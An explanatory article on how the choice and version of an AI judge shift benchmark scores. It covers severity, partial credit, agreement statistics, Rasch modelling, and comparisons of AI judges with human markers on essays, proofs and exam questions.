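# How the choice of AI judge changes evaluation scores, and the part played by partial credit

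## How an AI judge turns answers into scores

An AI judge is a large language model that scores the answers of another model or of a person. Evaluators use judges when no simple program can tell a good answer from a bad one, as with essays or medical advice, and when human experts would take too long to read thousands of answers. The published score is usually an average of the judge's verdicts, and it depends on which model is the judge. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had three judges score the same saved responses from 14 models on a test of following instructions in conversation. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 82.0% when it judged its own responses and 73.3% when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged them.

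Favouritism can explain only a small part of that gap. Opus 4.6 was the most lenient of the three judges for 12 of the 14 candidates (the models or people whose answers a judge scores). It gave Gemma 4 12B, a small open model from Google, 66.1%, while GPT-5.5 gave it 57.7%. GPT-5.5 is the more severe of these two judges. Severity is a steady tendency to score lower than a reference standard, and leniency is the opposite. Averaged over all candidates, the two judges' scores differed by about 7 points, but they ranked the candidates in almost the same order. A level shift is a change in the overall scores that leaves the order unchanged. Researchers disagree about how much such shifts matter, and they often name partly correct answers as the main cause.

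### From question to percentage

A program puts the question and the candidate's answer in a prompt for the judge, often with a reference answer (the official or expert-written correct answer) or a rubric (a list of criteria and the points each is worth). The judge returns a verdict in a fixed format. The program converts each verdict to a number and averages the numbers over all questions.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the first systematic account of using AI judges. Its judges either picked the better of two answers or graded a single answer, with or without a reference solution. The reference helped on questions that the judge might itself get wrong. On a small set of mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials without a reference and in 3 of 20 with one. In the paper's best-known result,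 GPT-4's choices between pairs of answers matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, the same rate at which people agreed with one another. That finding did much to justify replacing human raters with AI judges, but it does not measure how high or low a judge's scores are. The paper warned that absolute scores would probably fluctuate more than pairwise results if the judge model changed.

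Partial credit is a score between zero and full marks for an answer that is partly right. When a judge grades a single answer, the format of the verdict determines where partial credit enters. The simplest format is pass/fail. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) gave each judge a question from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, along with a model's answer and the verified answer, and asked for "correct" or "incorrect". Some answers are still partly right, and the judge has to mark each of them as one or the other.

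On a graded scale, the judge decides how much partial credit to give. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) gave judges an unweighted list of criteria and asked for one overall rating from 1 to 5. For one physiology question, the rubric required the answer to identify the hormone motilin and mention the migrating motor complex, a pattern of contractions in the gut. One response chose motilin but never mentioned the complex. Two judges given the same explicit rubric penalized this omission differently. GPT-4o-mini rated the response 4.00 and a DeepSeek model rated it 2.63, equivalent to 0.75 and 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. (The ratings have decimals because Liu and colleagues averaged the five possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each.)

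When a score is the sum of yes/no criteria, the judge decides only when a criterion counts as met, and no longer how much an omission lowers the score. In *MA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of operational planning, the judge lists the rubric items that a plan fails, and the base score is the fraction of items passed, with no partial credit within an item. Under such a rule, with two equally weighted items, the motilin answer would earn one half from any judge that noticed the omission.

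That remaining discretion can still change a score substantially, depending on how the program combines the items. Xu and colleagues also used yes/no criteria, but a candidate passed a task only by meeting all of them, and tasks had an average of 6.8 criteria. If criteria failed independently of one another, a judge that accepted 93% of them would pass 61% of tasks (0.93 to the power 6.8), and a judge that accepted 91% would pass 53%. A two-point difference on individual criteria would thus become an eight-point difference in the share of tasks passed. Real criteria do not fail independently, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism.

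### Partial credit in one formula

A simple model makes it possible to follow partial credit through all these formats. Let f be the share of a candidate's answers that are fully correct, h the share that are partly correct, and c the average credit, between 0 and 1, that the judge gives to the partly correct ones. If the judge gives full marks to every fully correct answer and nothing to every wholly wrong one, then

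score = f + c·h

If a candidate has f = 0.40 and h = 0.30, the remaining 30% of its answers are wholly wrong. A judge with c = 0.3 reports 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.49, and a judge with c = 0.7 reports 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.61. The 12-point gap is the difference in c multiplied by h. The two judges agree on every fully right and every wholly wrong answer. If each judge gives exactly its own c to every partly correct answer, their scores for individual answers correlate at about 0.91, which most readers would take as proof that the judges are interchangeable.

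The same formula covers pass/fail scoring, where c is the share of partly correct answers that the judge passes. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) provide an estimate of c in *Judging the Judges*, an earlier work with the same main title. They had judges mark short answers to trivia questions against reference answers and sorted one candidate's errors by type. The human markers counted a response as wrong if it contained only part of the required answer. GPT-4 Turbo passed about 66% of these responses, and Llama-3 70B, an open model from Meta, passed about 77%. Both judges marked as wrong more than 96% of the responses that named a wrong person or thing.

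If h is close to zero, the formula predicts that the choice of judge will hardly matter. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same stored outputs of nine models on 22 cybersecurity tasks, some of them with true-or-false questions. The two judges agreed on 99.6% of verdicts, and no candidate's score differed by more than 0.22 points between them. This fits the prediction, but nobody measured h in that study, so the match is only suggestive.

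Candidates also differ in h, so the gap between two judges' scores can vary from one candidate to another. In the results of Xu and colleagues, the gap between the judges Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 ranges from 4.3 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 8.7 points for Claude Opus 4.6. A large enough difference in h could even lead two judges to rank a pair of candidates in opposite orders.

The formula assumes that judges agree on whether an answer is right, but real judges sometimes don't. Liu and colleagues describe an ethics question whose rubric required the answer to say that a child's refusal to donate bone marrow should not be overridden. One response concluded that overriding the refusal could be justified. The DeepSeek judge gave it 1.96 out of 5, and GPT-4o-mini gave it 4.99. No value of c describes this kind of disagreement well, because the judges differ on whether the answer is right at all.

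### Which statistics can detect a level shift

Studies of judges report several measures of agreement, some of which cannot detect that one judge gives higher scores overall than another. The table applies these measures to the worked example, where one judge gives each partly correct answer 0.3 and the other gives it 0.7.

| Statistic | Value in the example | Response to a level shift |
|---|---|---|
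| Exact agreement | 70% | Falls, but gives neither size nor direction |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | Falls, but gives neither size nor direction |
| Correlation | 0.91 | None if every score moves by the same amount |
| Mean absolute error | 0.12 | Sets an upper limit on the shift, without direction |
| Signed mean difference | 0.12 | Measures the shift directly |
| Intraclass correlation, consistency form | 0.91 | None if every score moves by the same amount |
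| Intraclass correlation, absolute-agreement form | 0.87 | Falls, here only slightly |

Exact agreement is the share of answers to which two judges give the same score. Its weakness is that two judges who guess will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers on which the two judges agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by luck alone, given how often each judge uses each score. In the worked example, p_o is 0.70. By chance, both judges would give full marks with probability 0.4 × 0.4 and zero with probability 0.3 × 0.3, so p_e is 0.25 and kappa is 0.60. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

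The correction matters most when one verdict dominates. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, give the example of a label that applies to 95% of items. Two raters who used it at that rate without looking at the items would agree 90.5% of the time, so an observed agreement of 90% is worse than chance. One verdict also dominates in the instruction-following test, where about 90% of criteria pass under any judge and chance agreement is about 85%. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 gave the same verdict on 94.5% of the criteria that reached them, but their kappa is only 0.64.

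Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared exact agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, for 21 judges. On MT-Bench, the benchmark that Zheng and colleagues introduced, the judges matched human preferences in 79% to 85% of cases, while kappa lay between 0.38 and 0.51. Chance agreement cannot explain the whole gap, although Norman and colleagues say it does. With three evenly used labels (first answer better, second answer better, tie), chance agreement is one third, and 85% exact agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.78. Their exact-agreement figure leaves out the comparisons that people called ties, and kappa apparently includes them, so the two numbers describe different sets of items. On RewardBench, which has only two labels, the gap averaged about 10 points, close to what the correction for chance should yield. Reporting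 kappa next to exact agreement is still good practical advice, but the size of the MT-Bench gap should not be read as a measure of chance agreement.

Correlation measures whether two judges' scores rise and fall together. If one judge scored every answer exactly 10 points lower than the other, their correlation would still be 1. Spearman correlation uses only ranks, so it measures rank agreement, the extent to which two judges put the same answers or candidates in the same order. In the instruction-following test, the three judges' rankings of the candidates had a Spearman correlation of at least 0.97, even though the choice of judge shifted scores by 7 points.

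Mean absolute error is the average size of the difference between two sets of scores, regardless of sign. A large value can come from one set being consistently higher than the other, or from errors in both directions that cancel out when averaged. Telling these cases apart requires the signed mean difference, which Vaugrante and Hagendorff call bias. Their sentiment judges missed the average human rating of a sentence by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale, but a typical judge's bias over the whole set was 0.07 points.

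The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers. Researchers compute it in two forms. The consistency form, like ordinary correlation, is unaffected by a steady difference between judges. The absolute-agreement form counts that difference as error, but it is still 0.87 in the worked example because the answers' scores, which range from 0 to 1, vary far more than the judges' averages do. If a study doesn't name the form it used, readers can't tell whether its intraclass correlation could have reflected a steady difference between judges.

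An AI judge can agree with human markers on most answers and still give substantially different scores, as Thakur and colleagues showed in 2024. They deliberately chose an easy task, 400 trivia questions with short reference answers, on which human markers matched their own majority verdict 98.5% of the time. Some judges with high percent agreement gave candidates scores 10 to 20 points away from the human markers' scores. In pass/fail marking, the gap between two average scores can be as large as the share of answers on which the judges disagree, so 85% agreement allows a 15-point gap if all the disagreements are in the same direction. The best judges, GPT-4 Turbo and two large Llama models, still differed from the human scores by up to 5 points.

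Rankings held up better. A simple program that only checked whether the response contained the reference answer ranked the nine candidates almost exactly as people did (rank correlation 0.99), although its chance-corrected agreement with people on single answers was poor. Thakur and colleagues compare such a judge to a very strict teacher who marks everyone down equally.

Accuracy also hides the direction of a judge's errors. The judges that Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested on Humanity's Last Exam were right 96.5% of the time on average. On the 124 items where nearly all judge set-ups agreed, GPT-5.5 erred only by rejecting correct answers and Gemini 3.7 Flash only by accepting wrong ones. Two judges that are each 96.5% accurate could give scores as much as 7 points apart if one made only the first kind of error and the other only the second. The accuracy figure deserves some caution because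 Vaugrante and Hagendorff took most of their "correct" labels from the judges' consensus.

### Severity and the noise of a second run

Two scores can also differ because the same judge can give different verdicts on the same answers. A language model's output is partly random. Evaluators limit this by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, but some variation remains on commercially hosted models. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare the same two models' answers to 500 prompts three times, at temperature zero and on the same day. The overall scores were 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, but an average of 21.2% of the individual outcomes (win, tie or loss) changed from one run to another. Between the first two runs, 56 outcomes moved towards one model and 49 towards the other, so the changes nearly cancelled out in the overall score.

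Changing the judge increased disagreement, but a fair part of the disagreement was already present between repeated runs of the same judge. Measured by a version of kappa that penalises near misses less, agreement was 0.76 between repeated runs of GPT-4.1 and between 0.44 and 0.55 among GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The comparison is rough because the runs with different judges date from five months earlier.

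How large the noise is depends heavily on the task and the format of the verdict:

- In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, Claude Opus 4.5 checked 510 narrow rubric items five times and reached the same verdict every time on 99.2% of them.
- *Automated Grading of Handwritten Assessments with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) covers 435 geometry exams, which one judge marked four times on 28 yes/no criteria. Two runs differed by 0.58 points out of 40 on average, against about 1.9 points between the judge and human markers.
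- Physics marking shows both extremes. According to *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), repeated runs at temperature zero gave nearly identical marks on structured questions, but only about 10% of essays kept the same mark out of 20.
- Haldar and Hockenmaier found that the steadiest of their three judges gave the same verdict in three runs on just 61.3% of MT-Bench comparisons.

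AI judges seem to give more consistent verdicts when they apply narrow criteria than when they score an overall impression. But these studies also differ in subject and judge model, so they can't show how much of the difference is due to the format.

Averaging over more answers or more runs reduces the noise in a score. If the score of a single answer varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the variations are independent, the average over 500 answers has a standard deviation of 0.2/√500, or about 0.9 percentage points. Averaging four runs halves that. Repetition does not reduce the effect of a judge's severity. In the worked example, the judge with c = 0.3 would give 49% and the judge with c = 0.7 would give 61% however many times they were run. A consistent judge can also be biased in other ways. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, had the highest test-retest reliability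 that Norman and colleagues measured on MT-Bench, 0.992, but also the strongest tendency of all 21 judges to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of 12 judges on student essays, found that severity hardly changed with temperature and that repeating runs made a biased estimate more precise.

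## The view that a score belongs to the judge that gave it

Some researchers argue that a score depends on both the answer and the AI judge, so a percentage means little until readers know which judge gave it and how severe that judge is. Educational testing has treated human examiners this way for decades. An exam board, for example, would check how strict two examiners were before comparing the pupils they marked. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which deals with tests of how well people work with AI, describes frameworks that treat an automated marker as one more rater and require evidence of its agreement, severity and fairness.

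This view rests on the finding that judges differ consistently, and by more than chance. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, found that scores for the same outputs varied two to four times as much between three judges as they did over ten runs of one judge. On faithfulness, Mistral Large 3 gave an average score of 0.898 and GPT-4o Mini gave 0.823.

### The many-facet Rasch model

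The standard tool for separating a rater's severity from the quality of the answers is the many-facet Rasch model, which John Linacre published in 1989. It describes how likely a judge is to give one mark rather than the mark just below it:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

P_k is the probability that the judge gives mark k, and P_(k−1) is the probability of the next mark down. The terms on the right are:

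- θ, the quality of the answer.
- δ, the difficulty of the question or criterion.
- α, the severity of the judge. A higher α lowers the chance of the higher mark.
- τ_k, the threshold for category k, or how hard it is to get from mark k−1 to mark k. Half marks may come easily while the last step to full marks is hard.

The logarithm puts all four terms on one scale, measured in logits. If one judge is one logit more severe than another, its odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring marks are 0.37 times the other's.

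Suppose that a criterion earns zero, half or full marks, with thresholds of −1 and +1, and that an answer's quality matches the criterion's difficulty (θ − δ = 0). A judge of severity 0 gives half marks 58% of the time, and zero and full marks 21% of the time each, for an average of 0.50. A judge of severity 1 gives zero and half marks 47% of the time each and full marks 6% of the time, for an average of 0.30. For an excellent answer (θ − δ = 4), the two averages are 0.98 and 0.94. The stricter judge therefore lowers the middling answer's average by 0.20 but the excellent one's by only 0.04, because the excellent answer is so far above both thresholds that a shift of one logit rarely changes its mark. A steady severity is thus compatible with the assumption behind the formula f + c·h, that judges agree about answers that are clearly right or clearly wrong.

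To estimate the terms, researchers have several judges mark the same answers and look for the values that make the observed marks most probable. The equation contains only differences between terms, so if every answer were one logit better and every judge one logit more severe, the model would predict the same marks. The judges' scores alone can therefore show which of two judges is stricter, but not which is right. To determine that, researchers need a zero point from outside those scores, which they usually get by setting the severity of human marks to 0.

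The model makes three strong assumptions. Its terms don't interact, so a judge that is severe on one answer must be equally severe, in logits, on every other answer and criterion. Each answer has a single quality that is the same for all judges. And once quality, difficulty and severity are known, one mark should give no further information about another. If these assumptions hold, a comparison of two judges comes out the same whichever answers they mark, a property called invariance. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) explains that the Rasch tradition requires the data to fit the model. When the data don't fit, analysts treat the misfit as information about the raters or the criteria instead of adjusting the model until it fits.

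### Twelve judges and 2,377 essays

The fullest evidence for this view comes from *LLM Judges as Raters*, the August 2026 audit of essay marking. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Alibaba marked 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, and eleven of them also marked 1,400 English essays. Each judge marked each essay three times, under a plan fixed before data collection.

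The Portuguese essays can earn up to 200 points for each of five skills, in steps of 40. Compared with the human marks, the most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, gave 30 points more on average, and the most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave 189 points fewer. The gap between them is 219 points out of 1,000, which averages more than one step per skill. Its 95% confidence interval is 212 to 226 points, so it depends little on which essays were sampled.

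The judges' correlations with the human marks don't reflect these differences. All 12 lie between .47 and .56. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both have a correlation of .53, yet Sonnet's marks are 149 points lower on average. Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest correlation but marks 147 points below the human standard.

The identity of the judge accounted for 16.7% of the variance in the Portuguese scores. Differences between essays on the same topic accounted for 56.7%, particular combinations of judge and essay for 14.3%, repeated runs for 7.8%, and the essay topics for most of the rest. The judge's share varies widely by task. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), a multilingual study, it was 43.8% for summaries and 0.6% for translations.

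A share of 16.7% may seem modest, but it applies to the score of a single essay, and averaging over many essays shrinks every other source of variation. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, put this in a formula. With one judge and one answer per question, the variance of an average over n questions is

(σ²_question + σ²_answer + σ²_noise) / n + σ²_judge

The first part comes from the questions, the randomness of the candidate's answers and the noise in the marking, and it shrinks as n grows. The last part is the variance between judges, and n does not affect it. In the essay audit, scores for essays on the same topic had a standard deviation of 117 points, which falls to about 12 points for an average of 100 essays. The standard deviation between judges was 64 points, and averaging more essays would not reduce it.

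Zhu and colleagues attributed more than 94% of the variance in each candidate's MT-Bench score to the choice of judge, when the score was based on 80 questions and one judge drawn at random from five. Two of the five judges, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.3 70B, were older open models, so current leading models might differ less. The figure also covers only how high or low the scores were. If a judge scored every candidate higher or lower by the same amount, comparisons between those candidates would not change.

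Two trained human raters had also marked each of the English essays. The raters' average marks differed by about 1% of the score range, while the most severe and most lenient AI judges differed by 15% to 33%, depending on the set of essays. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because the extremes of 11 judges will usually be further apart than two raters, even if judges and raters are equally variable. But the judges still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the raters when measured by standard deviation, which allows for the difference in numbers. Every judge was also more severe than the raters on all four sets of essays.

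The audit has several weaknesses. It ran all the judges on one serving platform, Amazon Bedrock, and the way a platform runs a model may affect its marks. It also limited each reply to 100 tokens (word fragments), so the judges could not reason in writing before giving a mark. Finally, the statistical model fitted poorly because a judge's marks for the five skills of one essay were more alike than the model allows. The audit therefore uses the statistical model only as a description and checks every result about severity against plain averages, which are the source of the figures in points.

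The human marks for the Portuguese essays are an imperfect reference. They come from websites that correct practice essays, and the published data do not identify who marked each essay. It is therefore unclear whether Sonnet 4.6 is 189 points too severe or the websites' markers were partly too generous. But the human marks set only the zero point of the severity scale. When the audit measured severity from the judges' own average instead, the order of the judges and the 219-point spread stayed the same.

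The order of the judges is less stable in English. Kendall's tau compares two rankings and is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. When the rubric was reworded in the audit, the tau between the old and new severity rankings was .89 in Portuguese but only .56 in English, so more than a fifth of all pairs of judges switched order. The size of the spread was more stable, falling from 33% to 26% of the range on the one English set with a reported comparison.

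Severity in English thus seems to belong to the combination of a judge and its prompt. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* reports a similar result on mathematics tasks, where the choice of judge explained 22% of the variation in scores and the particular pairing of judge and prompting method explained another 30%. One judge, Gemma 27B, gave lower scores than the others when its prompt contained no examples, but its scores fell within their range under the other prompting methods.

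The audit also found no evidence that severity changes a leaderboard of judges, ranked by their agreement with human marks before and after a correction for severity. The largest reversal between two judges was .029 on the agreement scale, far below the .107 that could arise by chance, and the test could not have detected reversals smaller than about .11. The test did not include candidates, so it does not show whether a different judge would rank a group of AI models differently.

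### When a judge changes version

If scores belong to the judge, updating the judge can change the scores of the same answers. The audit included five pairs of older and newer models, and in each pair the severity changed by more than chance would explain. The table gives each model's average difference from the human marks on the Portuguese essays, in points out of 1,000. A negative figure means the model was more severe than the human markers.

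| Version change | Older model | Newer model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | −101 | −56 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −56 | −189 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −127 | −147 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | −148 | −23 | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | +30 | −40 | −71 |

(Two of the changes differ by a point from the rounded figures beside them.)

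The changes have no consistent direction, even within one model family. Claude Sonnet became more lenient with one update and much harsher with the next. If a school had switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two years, its average would have dropped by 133 points, about three quarters of the standard deviation of the human marks, with no change in the pupils' writing. Agreement with human marks also changed in four of the five cases, contrary to the audit's prediction that it would hide such shifts. But a school cannot tell from a change in agreement whether the new judge is harsher, or by how much.

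Evaluators cannot always choose when the judge changes. Between the Portuguese and the English marking, the provider restricted access to Claude Sonnet 4 as an outdated model, and it refused all 12 essays the audit used to check that its judges had not changed, so only 11 judges marked the English essays.

The audit's judges ran on a commercial platform, so a change in the model could not be distinguished from a change in how the platform ran it. Zhang and Yang (2026) avoided this problem in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* by using open models whose files they had fixed in advance. They used old and new versions from three model families to score 348 machine-learning research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations. Gemma 4 was more severe than Gemma 3 by the same amount on a small set of test proposals, but by only 0.11 on a wider pool, where the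 difference could have been zero. Severity can therefore change with the model alone, and newer versions are not always harsher, although people planning such updates often assume they are.

In the third family, the new version changed in a way that severity cannot describe. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the 300 proposals in the main pool the same score. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and when it had to list defects without giving a score, it found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones. It could still assess the proposals but failed to turn its assessments into scores. Its average score was higher than version 3.1's, so measuring severity alone would have made it look like a more lenient judge. Zhang and Yang distinguish three things that a new version can change: the overall level of the scores, the order of the answers, and the judge's ability to tell answers apart.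 The severity term in the Rasch model covers only the level.

Newer versions of a judge aren't reliably more accurate either. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compares successive judges on choosing the better of two answers. Accuracy on one test rose from 46% to 62% between the Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, but none of the nine comparisons between neighbouring MiniMax releases showed a reliable difference.

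### Judges against experts in mathematics and Arabic

University mathematics offers a firmer human standard than practice essays, since an expert can usually point to the step where a proof fails. In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), five AI models attempted 272 proof problems from ten areas of mathematics. Forty-eight experts with doctoral-level training marked the resulting proofs, of which there were more than 1,300. Two experts worked on each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. Seven AI judges then marked the same proofs with the same problem-specific rubrics. The possible scores were 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1. A proof with one isolated error earned 0.75 and a proof with one small oversight earned 0.9. Scores of 0.9 and above counted as a pass.

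The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%, GPT-5.2 Pro 74.1% and DeepSeek-V3 72.2%. Average scores were also more lenient, at 0.830 from GPT-5.2 Pro and 0.901 from Llama 4 Maverick, compared with 0.795 from the experts. The leniency persisted when the judges could only pass or fail a proof, and a stricter rubric barely changed it. Favouritism contributed almost nothing, since judges raised the scores of models from their own family by at most 0.033.

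A judge can have a pass rate close to the experts' without applying their standard. DeepSeek-V3 passed 39.6% of the proofs that the experts had failed and failed 12.3% of those they had passed. Because these errors, which make up 12.8% and 8.3% of all proofs respectively, mostly cancel out, the overall pass rate is only 4.5 points too high. That may be good enough for a benchmark score, but not for grading individual students, whose valid proofs could be failed.

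The direction of the bias also varied by branch of mathematics. In combinatorics, the study of counting and arranging objects, Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs 0.36 above the experts on average and Qwen 2.5 Max scored them 0.30 above. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.14 below the experts and Grok 4 scored 0.15 below. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that experts accept unstated steps in routine complex analysis calculations while the judges require them to be written out, and that in combinatorics the judges give higher scores to arguments that look rigorous. Neither explanation was tested directly. A single severity figure for DeepSeek-V3 would average over complex analysis, where it is too harsh, and other fields where it is too lenient.

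GPT-5.2 Pro matched the experts most closely across fields. It had written the first drafts of the rubrics, which the experts then revised to fit their own standards. This may have given it an advantage over the other judges.

AI judges were also mostly lenient in a very different subject. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026) tested three AI models with 103 questions about Egyptian and Iraqi dialect and culture, such as the everyday names for Iraqi banknotes. Native-speaker experts marked 302 responses with rubrics that gave points for required content and took points away for errors. Five AI judges then marked the responses, except those from their own company's models, for a total of 1,307 evaluations. Four of the five were more lenient than the experts: Grok 4.3 by 2.01 percentage points, Gemini 3.1 Pro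 by 3.32, Claude Opus 4.7 by 6.10 and Qwen Plus by 6.56. GPT-5.4 was 1.12 points more severe.

The design of the rubrics pushes this result towards leniency. The experts wrote separate penalties for each response, listing only errors they had found in it. A judge could raise the score by missing one of these errors, but it could not add a penalty of its own, so it could be harsher than the expert only on the required content. The human standard is also uncertain, because a single expert marked each response and the Egyptian experts were more lenient than the Iraqi ones. The consistent part of the difference between judges and experts was small compared with the rest. On a typical response, the judges' scores were 10 to 13 points above or below the expert's.

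These comparisons do not support a general claim that AI judges are harsh or lenient. Llama 4 Maverick scored the Portuguese essays 40 points lower than the human markers did and was harsher than trained raters on every set of English essays, but it was the most lenient of seven judges on mathematical proofs.

### Where a single severity falls short

In some evaluations, a single level of severity for each judge describes the differences in scores well. *SecRespond* (2026) uses three judges to score how AI agents deal with the aftermath of a computer break-in. For every agent, the GPT judge gave the lowest scores and the Claude and Gemini judges scored slightly above the average. The judges were a little stricter than a human security expert, although 98% of the scores in a sample were within one point of the expert's.

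The judges that Zhu and colleagues used on MT-Bench fit this description less well. Gemini 3 Flash gave its own answers an average of 9.88 out of 10, and Qwen 2.5 7B gave them 8.02. For Qwen's answers, Gemini gave 7.16 and Qwen gave 8.02. Gemini was more lenient than Qwen on the first set of answers and stricter on the second, so subtracting a constant from either judge's scores would not make the two agree. Qwen barely distinguished between the five candidates, scoring them all between 7.87 and 8.02.

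Rasch analysis can at least reveal such failures. Sachdeva and Boudol had nine AI models rate social media comments on ten questions about hatefulness and placed the models on a severity scale built from human ratings. All nine were less severe than the median human, meaning that they rated comments as hateful more readily. The researchers then added a correction for each pairing of a model with a question, and 30 of the 90 corrections differed significantly from zero. Given their overall severity, the models were more willing than expected to call a comment hate speech, and generally less willing than expected to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence.

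When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the questions, four of the nine models became significantly more severe. For GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, the odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring ratings fell by almost half.

Even with severity removed, judges and people can disagree about which answers are good. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted the Rasch model, which separates quality from severity, to human ratings of 1,600 news summaries and, separately, to ratings from 17 small open models. The two sets of quality estimates correlated at only 0.37. With only the larger models and the expert human raters included, the correlation rose to 0.69. In the essay audit, too, judges differed in how they scored particular essays, apart from their overall severity. These differences accounted for 14.3% of the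 variance, nearly as much as severity itself, and on some sets of essays a judge's severity also changed with the quality of the writing.

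## The view that a good answer key makes judges interchangeable

Most questions in a science or geography exam have an official answer that a judge can check responses against, but essays do not. Some researchers argue that almost any competent model will give the same marks if the prompt includes the official answer. If so, the large differences between judges arise mainly on questions that leave the standard to the judge. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, gives the most direct evidence for this view.

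Lin built a tool called Any-to-Bench that turns published exams into tests for AI models. One of the most capable models reads each exam once and extracts the questions, official answers and marking criteria. Cheaper models then do all the marking. This works only if a cheap judge gives the same marks as an expensive one.

### Twenty-four exam questions and 3,456 marks

Lin tested this on 24 questions from Taiwanese national exams, covering eight subjects and worth between 1 and 25 points each. The answers were written by GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, and Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-sized one, each relative to its own model family. Each model was run at low, medium and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before replying, which gave six candidates.

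The same six set-ups then judged the candidates' answers, along with a blank sheet and a sheet of the exam boards' published answers, which let Lin check both ends of the scale. Each judge marked all eight sheets of 24 answers three times, for a total of 3,456 marks. The blank sheet earned zero every time, and the official answers averaged 99.0% of full marks.

Differences between the candidates' answers accounted for 95.6% of the variance in their scores, and differences between the judges for only 0.2%. Nearly all the rest came from how particular judges scored particular answers. More reasoning effort raised Luna's score from 79.0% to 93.4% when it was answering questions. Changing a judge's reasoning effort changed the average mark by at most 0.6 points out of 100.

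Two stronger and more expensive models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, also marked every sheet once at each level of effort. On a typical answer, their marks were 3.0 to 3.9 points from the consensus of the cheap judges. Each cheap judge's marks were 2.3 to 4.2 points from the consensus of the other five cheap judges, so the expensive models differed from the cheap ones about as much as the cheap ones differed from one another.

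The judges' 0.2% share of the variance doesn't by itself show that they agree, because it depends on how much the answers differ as well as on how much the judges do. In three of Lin's four groups of questions, the answers' scores had a standard deviation of more than 20 points. If the judges' averages have a standard deviation of 1 point, they contribute only about (1/22)², or 0.2%, of the variance. The cheap judges were that close. With the stronger models included, the differences are a little larger. Averaged over the three levels of effort, Luna gave the candidates 88.1% and Opus 5 gave them 84.9%. That 3-point gap is too large to be noise from repeated marking if Opus 5 varies between runs about as much as the cheap judges do. It is still far smaller than the 219 points out of 1,000 that separated the harshest and most lenient judges in *LLM Judges as Raters*.

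### Removing the criteria, then the official answer

Lin uses "rubric" to mean the official answer and the marking criteria together. To find out which of the two kept the judges in agreement, Lin had the six cheap judges re-mark the same answers to 12 questions that allowed partial credit, first with only the official answer and then with neither.

Removing the criteria changed the results very little. The absolute-agreement intraclass correlation rose from 0.880 to 0.888, and scores rose by 1.6 points out of 100. The marks became slightly less uniform, with the average gap between the highest and lowest of the six marks for an answer widening from 12.2 to 14.5 points.

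When Lin took away the official answer too, the correlation fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 7.4 points. The judges also became worse at telling the candidates apart on questions they could only check against the official answer, where the differences between candidates' scores shrank to about a third of their previous size. The scores stayed as far apart as before on a mathematics question and one of the civics questions, which a judge could answer for itself. Reasoning effort now affected the marks as well, with Luna's drifting 14.3 points from the original consensus at low effort and 11.4 at high effort.

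This bunching of the scores explains part of the fall in the correlation, since an intraclass correlation drops whenever the answers' scores become more alike. Lin shows the effect on six other questions, for which the exam boards had published no criteria. The judges' marks for a typical answer were 8 points apart, about the same as on questions with detailed criteria, but the correlation was only 0.466 because nearly every answer received the same mark.

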